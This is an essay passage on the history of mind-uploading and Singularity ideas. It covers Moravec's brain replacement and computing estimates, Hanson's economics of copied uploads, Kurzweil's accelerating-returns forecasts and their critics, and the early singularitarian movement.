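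Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book for *The New Yorker*, compared the button to the switches in expensive audio shops that let a customer change components without interrupting the music. The comparison is good, and it also shows the weakness of the test, since a short press checks only how the layer responds to signals at that moment. Brain tissue also changes as a person learns. A program that matched it perfectly for a minute might be unable to form a memory the next day, after the surgeon had thrown the tissue away. Small errors could also add up to a large one, because the patient judges each layer against a brain that is already partly simulation, and there are a few hundred layers if each is half a millimetre thick.

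Even people who liked the idea doubted that anyone could carry it out. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, called it neat but added that "the complications here boggle the mind". Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explained some of them in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical study of how a computer might reproduce a particular brain. One is that a living brain moves. In cats, each heartbeat shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres, and each breath by 300 to 950. Magnetic resonance, which Moravec's surgeon relies on, is also too coarse to capture synapses, the junctions between neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom put its limit in living tissue at about 7.7 micrometres, because water molecules drift during the scan, although one experiment had reached less than 4 micrometres in 30 hours.

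Gradual replacement would also require a machine to measure living cells while connecting with them at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that anyone with such technology could certainly scan a brain by taking it apart. They therefore thought gradual replacement was unlikely to come first, though people might eventually prefer it. On that reasoning, the first upload would resemble Martin's proposal, which involved a frozen brain, more than Moravec's, which involved a conscious patient.

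### Other ways out of the brain

In his undated essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec offered alternatives "for the squeamish". The simplest was to scan the whole brain at once, without surgery, and build the new person while the old one waited. He knew many people would call the result a mere copy. He answered with pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern and survives wherever the pattern continues.

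Another proposal used a small computer instead of a brain scan. People would carry the computer, perhaps worn like glasses, through the prime of their lives. Its makers would program it in advance with what all human minds have in common and the owner's genetic makeup. It would watch and listen, perhaps record brainwaves, and learn to predict everything its owner did, until it could fool the owner's friends on the telephone. When the owner died, somebody would install it in a mechanical body, and it would take over the owner's life and responsibilities.

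Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was unlikely to work as a way to emulate a brain, because a lifetime's recording contains too little information. They estimated that it would hold less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, out of about 10²² possible connections between pairs of neurons. Specifying which of these connections exist takes more than 26 bits per synapse, so a description of the wiring alone, without the strength of each connection, would be about 13 times as long as the recording. This is a strong argument against recovering a particular brain from its owner's behaviour, but a weaker one against Moravec's mimic, which starts with general knowledge of human minds and only has to learn what makes one person different. Still, a mimic could reproduce everything other people can observe about its owner and lack memories and thoughts that never affected anything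 the computer recorded.

Moravec's third alternative used the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had found that they could cut it to treat epilepsy with surprisingly few side effects. Each half kept working on its own, and only careful experiments revealed the effects of the cut. Moravec proposed to cut the bundle and connect both ends to a computer. At first the computer would relay signals between the halves and learn from them. Later it would add messages of its own, and as the brain aged it would take over the failing functions.

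This resembles Boswell's plan, and Moravec saw another version in Vinge's story *True Names*. In it, an old woman with advancing senility writes programs to replace her mental abilities as she loses them, and hopes to finish before she dies. Sandberg and Bostrom did not count such transfers as brain emulation, because nobody copies the brain. Instead, the machine gradually takes over the brain's functions and eventually works without it. Whether the resulting person has much in common with the original would depend on what the machine had learned before each part of the brain failed.

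### How much computing does a brain need?

Moravec also estimated how powerful the computer would have to be. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he multiplied 40 billion neurons by 1,000 possible changes of state per second and concluded that a brain had about as much computing power as a million of the computers AI researchers then used. For *Mind Children*, he based his estimate on the retina instead, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers had already written programs that did similar work.

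The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres, each of which reports on a spot, line or movement in one part of the image about ten times a second. A computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. So the retina's work comes to

1,000,000 fibres × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Scaling this up to the whole brain is harder, because neurons in the retina are unusually small. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions per second. This was 10,000 times the power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.

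| How to scale up from the retina | Factor | Whole brain, instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| By number of neurons | 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| Compromise in *Mind Children* | 10,000 | 10 trillion |
| By volume, as Moravec did in 1998 | 100,000 | 100 trillion |

To get this result, Moravec assumed, without direct evidence, that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. The retina does one well-understood job, mostly on signals that flow in one direction, whereas much of the brain stores memories and feeds its outputs back into itself. The choice of factor matters less for his dates, because he found that the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between the lowest and highest rows would close in about 13 years. He expected a supercomputer to reach ten trillion instructions per second in a little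 over twenty years and a personal computer to do so in forty.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he had scaled the 1988 figure by neuron count, but the article from the time gives the compromise. He later scaled by volume instead, which gave 100 trillion instructions per second. More importantly for uploading, he admitted in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that this new figure allowed each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which is "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron", since a neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. The estimate was for efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons together.

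Moravec estimated the computing power needed for a machine as capable as a person, but his operation copies one particular person's tissue. A vision program can detect edges without imitating any real retina, whereas a replacement for part of someone's brain has to reproduce that part's habits and flaws. In his 1976 essay, the surgeon occasionally saves computing power by combining several clumps into one more efficient program, but his estimate doesn't show that such savings are possible throughout the brain.

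Carlsmith reviewed this kind of estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), after consulting more than 30 experts. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody knows how much computing is needed to reproduce it fully. He preferred estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, which gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Moravec's 1988 figure is at the bottom of that range. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, but this too was an estimate for performing tasks as well as a brain does.

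Running a copy of a particular brain could take far more computing power. Carlsmith described a 2020 experiment in which researchers trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Their network needed about 20 billion operations per second. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, or 200 million times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith did not treat this as strong evidence, because a smaller network might do as well and the researchers had demanded very precise predictions. It isn't clear how much precision uploading would need.

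### Keeping up with the machines

Moravec wanted the operation because he expected machines to outcompete people. In 1976 he argued that machines with only human-level ability would be cheaper than people to produce and maintain, could operate in space without heavy life support, and could engineer their own improvements. Communities with more machines and fewer people would therefore grow faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. He was content for machines to inherit human culture, but "for the egomaniacs among us" he suggested a way to join them.

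Moravec considered two less drastic options and rejected both. Genetic engineers could improve the body, but it would still be made of protein, which survives only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and its neurons would still switch fewer than 1,000 times a second. He called the result "just a second-rate kind of robot". Surgeons could move the brain into a robot body, but that would leave the person's intelligence as limited as before. He saw little point in living a very long time if superintelligent machines had to simplify their discoveries for him to understand them.

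An uploaded person would be able to control how fast they thought. At a thousand times normal speed, a month would feel like 83 years. Speed alone provides only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human mind running fast, and Moravec realised that it wouldn't be enough. He thought one of the first things people would do was delay the onset of boredom. Then they would enlarge their memories and begin to exchange memories and skills with others. Because somebody else would usually have better skills, the incentive to swap would be "overwhelming", and in the long run people would remember mostly what had happened to others.

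This largely defeats the purpose of uploading, because the pressure that drives people to upload continues afterwards and makes their own memories obsolete next. As early as 1976, Moravec had foreseen "a gradual erosion of individuality", and he had asked only for a way to keep people's essential humanness temporarily, "until we think of something better". Leithauser objected more basically that Moravec was unwise to pass over the question of whether machines could reproduce everything in a human mind, since he thought the rest of the book depended on the answer.

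### If uploads come first

In Moravec's account, people upload because intelligent machines have already overtaken them, and a robot performs the surgery. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) reversed the order, with uploads arriving before machines designed to be intelligent. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and later became an economist, thought that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, and that copying it might be easier. Programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding what it does, provided they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers could upload a brain without knowing how it produces thought, provided they knew how each small part responds to its neighbours. Hanson's later talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, listed three requirements: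 cheap and fast parallel computers, detailed scans of individual brains, and good models of every type of brain cell.

Hanson thought the most dramatic consequences would come from copying. It takes decades to raise and train a human worker, but a factory could produce copies of a trained upload as fast as it could make the hardware. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find life worth living after repaying a loan for its brain and body. As long as wages are above that minimum, she or others like her will keep making copies. Wages for contract lawyers then fall to about the lowest that any one capable upload will accept, and many of the lawyers are copies of that upload.

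As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 human lawyers each earn $100,000 a year. A copy costs $15,000 a year to run, owes $5,000 a year in loan repayments and wants $5,000 a year for itself, so it will work for $25,000. Suppose also that clients buy sixteen times as much legal work when the price falls to a quarter.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Annual wage | $100,000 | $25,000 |
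| Number of lawyers | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| Total wages | $10 billion | $40 billion |

Total wages have quadrupled, but $24 billion of the $40 billion goes to hardware and power, $8 billion goes to lenders, and the uploads keep $8 billion. If another upload is willing to keep only $2,000, it will work for $22,000, and its copies will replace the first lawyer's. If the cost of hardware and power then halves, the wage falls to $14,500. Wages fall with running costs even if no upload wants them to, because somebody will always accept slightly less, unless the few capable uploads can agree to hold out for more.

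The gains also depend on demand. If clients bought only four times as much work, total wages would stay at $10 billion, and clients would receive most of the benefit through lower prices. In both cases, a human lawyer with no investments would lose her livelihood. Hanson advised his readers to prepare by relying less on their earning power and more on shares and property, or even by selling fractions of their future wages. He argued that an upload economy would increase total wealth, so people who owned a broad share of it could stop working "yet get richer and richer".

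Hanson returned to the scenario in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he called the uploads "ems", short for emulations. He told Gizmodo that a firm could train one em as a good lawyer "and then make a billion copies", and that the em economy might double every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and $1,000 in a fund that kept pace would become about $4 million. People with no savings would get none of that return. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who described his usual reaction to Hanson's research as "No way! Impossible!", followed by years of thinking about it.

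### Would people put up with it?

Hanson accepted that few people would agree to live in a million copies on subsistence pay, but argued that a few would be enough. Because copies inherit their original's values almost perfectly, the population would soon consist mainly of copies of the willing, and lenders would seek out such people as the most likely to repay. He expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever values earned a lineage the best long-term return. The survivors would give up any comfort that did not pay for itself, though they would not be as poor as possible, and many would regard the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

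This reply is strong as a prediction but much weaker as a defence of the outcome, because people who think such a life is bad would become a tiny minority without having changed their minds. Hanson argued that highly copied uploads would be doing what they preferred, like parents who choose children over a richer life without them. But he also expected investors to look for people with "the most extreme and pliable values", and he feared that somebody might use drugs or torture to make uploads more compliant, although he doubted that this would be necessary. Thieves might also steal a single copy, make millions more from it and put them to work as slaves.

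Hanson thought a government ban on uploading would only delay it unless the whole world agreed, and even then people might upload in secret. He argued that delay would make matters worse because computers would keep improving in the meantime. By then, the first few dozen people to upload could be copied billions of times and fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. He preferred to tax uploads and compensate the losers, though he conceded that political systems often fail to make such bargains and warned against especially heavy taxes.

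Six years later, in a mailing-list discussion, Hanson (2000), in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, predicted that companies would create most of the first uploads, because running them would become profitable long before ordinary people could afford a non-destructive scan. Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, answered that cheap enough hardware would take a while to arrive, and that uploads would then have to compete with humans who had improved themselves. That would slow the fall in wages, but would stop it only if the improvements kept getting cheaper as quickly as computers did.

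Uploads might also refuse to repay their loans and take everything by force. Hanson compared this to a revolt by short people against tall people, which doesn't happen because the two groups live together and the short would have to wonder who would be attacked next. He therefore wanted uploads to work, trade and borrow alongside everyone else. His own description of uploads makes that difficult, because he calculated that an upload 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times as fast as a person. If a human friend took one minute to answer a question, the upload would experience a wait of more than four hours, and it would live through about 260 years for each year of the friend's retirement. Humans who lived on their investments would need property rights to last that long among people they could barely talk to.

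The scenario also assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI. If AI comes first, employers will not need to copy a brain to get a worker. In a footnote, Hanson suggested that the computers of 1994 might already be powerful enough for a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer". The argument about wages would still hold, because it requires only a capable worker that owners can copy cheaply, and Hanson recommended the same investments in either case. But owners would not necessarily have to pay an AI a wage, so the price of labour could equal the cost of running the AI. The human lawyer who had hoped to profit by becoming the one everybody copied would lose that opportunity, because employers could copy the AI instead.

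## How did Ray Kurzweil turn the Singularity into a merger of humans and machines?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesisers, took up forecasting for commercial reasons. In the 1970s he concluded that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so he began to model how fast computers, memory and communications were improving. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended by predicting that machines would overtake human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century, but like Vinge, he found it hard to see beyond that point. In his later books he concluded that people would merge with the machines and so still be able to understand what was happening.

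### How the definition moved

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life after human and machine thought had begun to blur together. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in a text conversation, and he has kept that date ever since. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he adopted Vinge's term "Singularity", using it to mean technological change so fast and deep that it formed "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He considered the merger of biological and non-biological intelligence its most significant implication.

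In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) made the merger more central, calling the Singularity its culmination. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he defined the Singularity as the merger itself. He predicted that people will merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them, and wrote that "this event is what I mean by the Singularity". Under this definition, the arrival of a superhuman AI that nobody had merged with would not begin the Singularity, although it would under Vinge's.

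| | 2001 | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Singularity is | A rupture caused by very fast change | A period of fast change, ending in merger | The merger itself |
| Time for computing per dollar to double | 1 year | About 1 year | About 16 months |
| Main source of human-level software | Copying the brain's design | Copying the brain's design | Trained neural networks |
| Where the extra thinking happens | Nanorobots in the brain | Nanorobots in the brain | Virtual neurons in the cloud |

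### The law and its mathematics

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming that progress will continue at its present speed. He estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He gets that total by giving each decade the rate it reaches only at its end. If the rate doubles continuously, the total is closer to 15,000, but this hardly weakens his point. More seriously, he has no independent way to measure a "year of progress".

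His explanation is the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which the next stage uses. For example, engineers design new computers on existing ones. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which adds a second feedback loop. In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all technology and to biological evolution. By 2024 he had narrowed it to information technologies such as computing.

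The 2001 essay contains a simple model. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

*V* = *C*₁*W*

*W* = *C*₂ ∫ *V* d*t*

According to the first, computing power is proportional to knowledge. According to the second, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they mean that knowledge grows in proportion to itself:

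d*W*/d*t* = *C*₁*C*₂*W*, so *W* = *W*₀e^(*C*₁*C*₂*t*)

Exponential growth is therefore a result of the model, but only because Kurzweil assumed strict proportionality. To get faster growth, he adds total spending on computing, *N*, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to *N* × *V*. If *N* = e^(*at*), the solution is

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*C*₁*C*₂/*a*)(e^(*at*) − 1)]

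This is a double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil mistakenly printed a formula with only the square of time in its exponent, which grows more slowly. His assumptions do support a double exponential, though one of them is the growth in spending, which he did not derive.

The first assumption matters most. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, the model would reach infinity on a definite date, as Good's loop does in the four-year example. If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, and spending stayed flat, it would grow in a straight line. Steady exponential growth lies exactly between these cases. Kurzweil called his assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. But building that multiplication into the model would have produced the infinite growth that he says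 will not happen.

### From a price curve to 2045

Kurzweil also fitted a curve to 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil estimated that the human brain can perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second in each connection. This is 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure. Assuming a population of ten billion, he put the capacity of the whole human race at 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second.

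| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000, from the formula | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

On this curve, $1,000 buys computing power equivalent to one human brain at the end of 2023 and to all human brains in 2049, the years Kurzweil gave. He calculated that the first date would slip by only about nine years if a brain needed a thousand times more computing than he supposed, and by about 24 years if it needed a billion times more. Critics who dispute his brain estimate therefore do little to weaken his forecast, which depends far more on the curve continuing to steepen.

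The growth rate of computing per dollar hasn't risen as Kurzweil expected. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, but his 2001 formula gives about 220,000 times for 2005 to 2023. The reported gain means computing per dollar doubled every 16 months, whereas the formula predicted that the doubling time would fall to 11 months by 2023. At the actual pace, the twentyfold shortfall amounts to a delay of less than six years. It does more to weaken the claim that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, because his own later figures don't show that acceleration.

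The year 2045 comes from a further calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. For the 2005 book, Kurzweil rounded the brain down to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. The computers bought each year would then perform

10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

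Kurzweil decided that computing power equal to all human brains combined would not yet be a profound enough change to count as the Singularity. He put the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he projected that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's purchases of computing would total 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts describes that threshold as a guess about how much computing would greatly disrupt society. The choice of a billion rather than a thousand does not follow from the price curve.

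The last step also needs a billionfold improvement in price between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is 30 doublings, or one every five or six months. If each doubling took 16 months, all 30 would take 40 years and end in the early 2070s.

Kurzweil has nevertheless kept the 2045 date but predicts a smaller gain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by that year. In the 2024 book, he predicts that the non-biological part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part in the 2030s, and that people will have extended their minds millions of times over by 2045. Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or 13 years at the slower pace, so the date is at least arithmetically possible again.

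### Six epochs and the cloud

Kurzweil presents the merger as the next stage in the history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs according to where information is stored.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
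| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that has absorbed the methods of biology, including those of the brain |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

Each epoch creates the means for the next. For instance, DNA built animals with brains, and one species used its brain and thumbs to build technology. In 2024 Kurzweil thought that humanity was still in the fourth epoch and that a machine passing the Turing test would begin the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from the Earth and turns matter into "computronium", which is matter arranged to compute as densely as physics allows. The scheme makes the merger look like the continuation of a long trend, but the last two of its six epochs are forecasts.

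The tool for the merger was to be the nanobot, a robot the size of a blood cell or smaller. In the 2001 version, people would swallow or inject billions of nanobots by about 2030, and these would travel through the capillaries of the brain and communicate by radio. They would have several uses:

- They would scan the brain from inside, so that engineers could copy its design.
- They would block the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin and substitute those of a virtual world, while redirecting commands meant for the limbs to a virtual body.
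- They would make new connections between neurons, break old ones and add artificial networks, eventually expanding human memory a trillionfold.

Kurzweil thought nanobots were better than surgical implants because they could take up billions of positions and leave on command, whereas an implant occupies only one place or a few. He proposed using the existing blood vessels instead of the web of electrodes that had daunted Vinge. As evidence that electronics and neurons could communicate without touching, he pointed to "neuron transistors" at Germany's Max Planck Institute, which scientists had used to control the movements of a living leech from a computer.

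By 2024 Kurzweil had moved most of the added machinery in his forecast outside the head. He expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. These will simulate further layers of neurons above the natural ones, allowing ideas more abstract than anyone can now form. That would be closer to Vinge's strong superhumanity than to a human mind running fast. Miles's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us 'Godlike'* describes a talk in which Kurzweil gave a lighter version, promising that people would become funnier, sexier and better at expressing love.

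Thought then becomes mostly non-biological because the brain's capacity is fixed while the artificial part's capacity keeps doubling. If the artificial part starts at a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubles every 16 months, it matches the brain after about 13 years and has a thousand times the brain's capacity after about 27. But even if most of the computation took place in the artificial part, the person might not experience it as their own thought, just as having a fast computer on their desk doesn't make someone think faster.

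### Where he parted from Vinge

Vinge expected the human era to end when machines overtook people. Kurzweil thought it would continue, because machines that people design and join with "will be human, even if they are not biological". Vinge had denied that a superhuman machine would be humanity's tool, but Kurzweil expected unenhanced people to see such minds as devoted servants. He thought looking after these people would take only a trivial part of the new intelligence.

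Kurzweil gives little reason to expect this devotion. In an imaginary conversation in the 2005 book, a woman named Molly worries that a machine will keep her happy and uninformed. He replies that he would expect the new intelligence to respect its biological heritage. That may turn out to be true, but machines could descend from humans, and be called human, without respecting that heritage.

Kurzweil and Vinge also disagreed about what kind of change the Singularity would be. In Kurzweil's account, growth rates stay finite, and the change looks like a rupture only to people whose minds haven't kept up. He expected those who merge with machines to improve fast enough to adapt. Kevin Kelly had criticised the book's use of exponential growth. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of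 infinity. He thought it was difficult but not impossible to see past the horizon. His books therefore describe the 2030s and 2040s in great detail, although Vinge had said no honest writer could do this.

Kurzweil's smooth curve is hard to reconcile with his account of what happens along it. He imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and work a million times faster, and concludes that they would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century and the extra intelligence adds nothing. If the intelligence did add something, progress should jump above the old trend. Kurzweil argues that machine designers allow the trend to continue once people can no longer keep up, but this is open to Yudkowsky's objection to extending a curve based on the work of human engineers.

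### S-curves and the chart of milestones

The standard objection to any exponential trend is that it runs out of resources. Rabbits in a new country, for example, multiply until they have eaten the grass. Their numbers follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens near a limit. Kurzweil accepted this for each individual technology, and predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. But he counted five successive computing technologies (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) and observed that a new one had taken over each time the old one slowed. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to come next.

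The price of computing kept falling after 2019, which gives Kurzweil some support, though manufacturers were still using silicon. But four successful changes of computing technology don't guarantee a fifth, and a series of S-curves can itself be part of a larger S-curve. The physicist Theodore Modis made this objection. He had combined lists of major events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the invention of the transistor, into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil reproduced as proof of continual acceleration. Modis thought an S-curve described them at least as well, with the present near its steepest point, in which case change would soon begin to slow.

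The early part of a curve can't show whether growth is exponential or will level off in an S-curve. An S-curve that has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling is only 1 per cent below the matching exponential, and at 10 per cent it is 10 per cent below. Dates for the origin of language or the first stone tools are far less accurate than that. A steady exponential also has no "knee", the point where Kurzweil says growth suddenly becomes explosive. It multiplies by the same factor every decade, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

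Another weakness of the milestones is that, taken literally, they put the Singularity in 2005, the year Kurzweil published the chart. On the chart, two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, about half the time between the origin of life and the present. Fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web, again about half the time between the personal computer and 2005. If every gap is half the time that remains, infinitely many milestones fit in before 2005, just as infinitely many machine generations fitted into four years.

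A simpler explanation is that people divide recent history more finely than the distant past. Kurzweil answered that 15 separate lists of events show the same pattern. But modern authors compiled all 15 lists and probably share the same bias.

### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have raised a more direct objection to the mathematics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared the growth of several technologies with the number of people working on them. They found that the chip industry had sustained Moore's law for decades by hiring more researchers, and that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

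Kurzweil pointed out that computing had grown from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenue of over a trillion dollars, and he took this growth in resources as a reason to expect acceleration. On Bloom's evidence, however, the industry needed the growing effort just to maintain its pace.

In Kurzweil's own model, this corresponds to computing power rising less than proportionally with knowledge. If spending grows exponentially, computing power does too, but its doubling time stays constant instead of shrinking. The 16-month doubling he reported in 2024 fits this version better than his original one.

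It would also mean that the trend depends on a research effort that keeps growing, and the world has a limited supply of engineers. Kurzweil's best answer is that machines will do the research. That could work, because an AI researcher costs less to copy than a human one does to train. But then the law depends on the success of AI, which he had used the law to predict.

### Allen and the complexity of the brain

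Kurzweil has always conceded that a computer with the brain's capacity would not automatically think like a person. In 2001 his "most compelling" plan for the software was to scan a brain and copy its design. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged this in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument that human-level software requires a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains without that understanding, or an equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought the first was unlikely by 2045, because science had barely begun to understand the brain and would have to speed up enormously. Each discovery also tends to reveal further complexity, which he and Greaves called a "complexity brake".

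Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and appeared not to have read the book whose title he was adapting. Kurzweil had answered the point about complexity in that essay. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them repetitive, so the initial design of the brain is roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word. A finished brain contains over ten million times more information, but it acquires this through experience and is full of repeated patterns. Engineers had already modelled part of the auditory system in software that could locate and identify sounds, using far less computation than the neurons do.

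This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit in the brain needs a separate explanation. It is weaker as a forecast, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand. A genome directs the growth of cells, but researchers can't tell from it how the brain works, just as they couldn't learn a city's traffic patterns from its building regulations.

AI developers have since avoided much of the problem by taking the third approach on Allen's list. In 2024 Kurzweil credited the recent advances to neural networks with many layers, which became practical when computing was cheap enough to train them on large amounts of data. These networks are only loosely based on biology. Kurzweil had shown some foresight, since his 2001 essay also predicted that computers would learn by reading the world's books and journals. But the merger still requires an understanding of the brain.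 To add layers to a person's neocortex, engineers would need to know what its signals mean and how to reply to them, so Allen's objection remains much stronger against the merger than against AI.

### Things that don't shrink or speed up

In 2001 Kurzweil argued that size and cost were the only remaining obstacles to nanobots, and that existing trends would remove both. He estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a robot one millimetre wide would shrink to the width of a red blood cell in about 29 years, which agrees with his date of 2030.

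Richard Jones, a British physicist who works on nanotechnology, thinks such machines can't simply be smaller versions of large ones. At the scale of molecules, surfaces stick together and water molecules constantly batter everything. Living cells are built from soft parts that exploit these conditions, which would hinder tiny gears and rods. His objection doesn't rule out nanobots made from biological materials. Kurzweil has since moved in that direction, and the nanobots in the talk that Miles reported are made from strands of DNA. But designing those is a new problem in biochemistry, and nobody can tell from a chart of shrinking components when it will be solved.

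Jones also has a political objection. In *Transhumanism has never been modern*, an essay on his blog Soft Machines, he traces the belief in inevitable progress to medieval prophecies that history would pass through three predetermined ages. He grants that good ideas can have religious origins, but he worries that people who think technology will advance whatever they do have less reason to work for it. Kurzweil's curves are open to this criticism because every advance they plot depended on somebody choosing to pay for it.

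Another complaint, made in *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, is that he picks the technologies that fit his law. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of the 2024 book, offers a counterexample: "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes", which take a certain time to grow however fast farmers exchange information. In medicine, the cost of reading a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent, according to Kurzweil, yet drugs still have to be tested in living bodies, which takes months or years.

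Kurzweil expects medicine to have largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. But if a ten-year trial of a treatment for ageing began in 2030, it would finish in 2040, however fast computers became. He hopes that simulated biology will replace much of this testing. Before doctors could rely on such a simulation, though, researchers would have to check its predictions against real patients as they aged, which would also take years.

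## Who were the singularitarians, and what did they come to disagree about?

By the time Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, others had been discussing similar ideas in magazines and on mailing lists for more than fifteen years. Some called themselves singularitarians, meaning they expected the Singularity and thought people should work to bring it about or steer it. Most came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits. At first the most active of them wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. After 2002 they came to think it would probably wipe out humanity unless its makers gave it the right goals, while Kurzweil and his followers still expected humans to merge with machines and be better off for it.

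### Extropians and transhumanists

The philosopher Max More and a few other futurists in southern California started the Extropian movement in 1988, and it soon spread abroad through its mailing list. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012), the Extropians hoped to live indefinitely and move their minds into tiny machines. They were also anarcho-capitalists, who believe that free markets should replace the state, and they blamed regulation for slow medical progress.

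In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and more open to other politics. They wanted mainstream scientists to listen to them, so they said less about an imminent break with the existing order. Hughes, a sociologist who later served as the association's executive director, thinks this left an opening for the singularitarians, who had no reservations about discussing such a break.

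Yudkowsky met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on the Extropians' list. In July 2000 the two men and Sabine Stoeckel, who later married Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta. Yudkowsky was 20 and self-taught. That February he had started SL4, a mailing list named after "Shock Level Four", the highest level on his scale of how disturbing ideas about the future are.

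| Year | Organisation | Leading people | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
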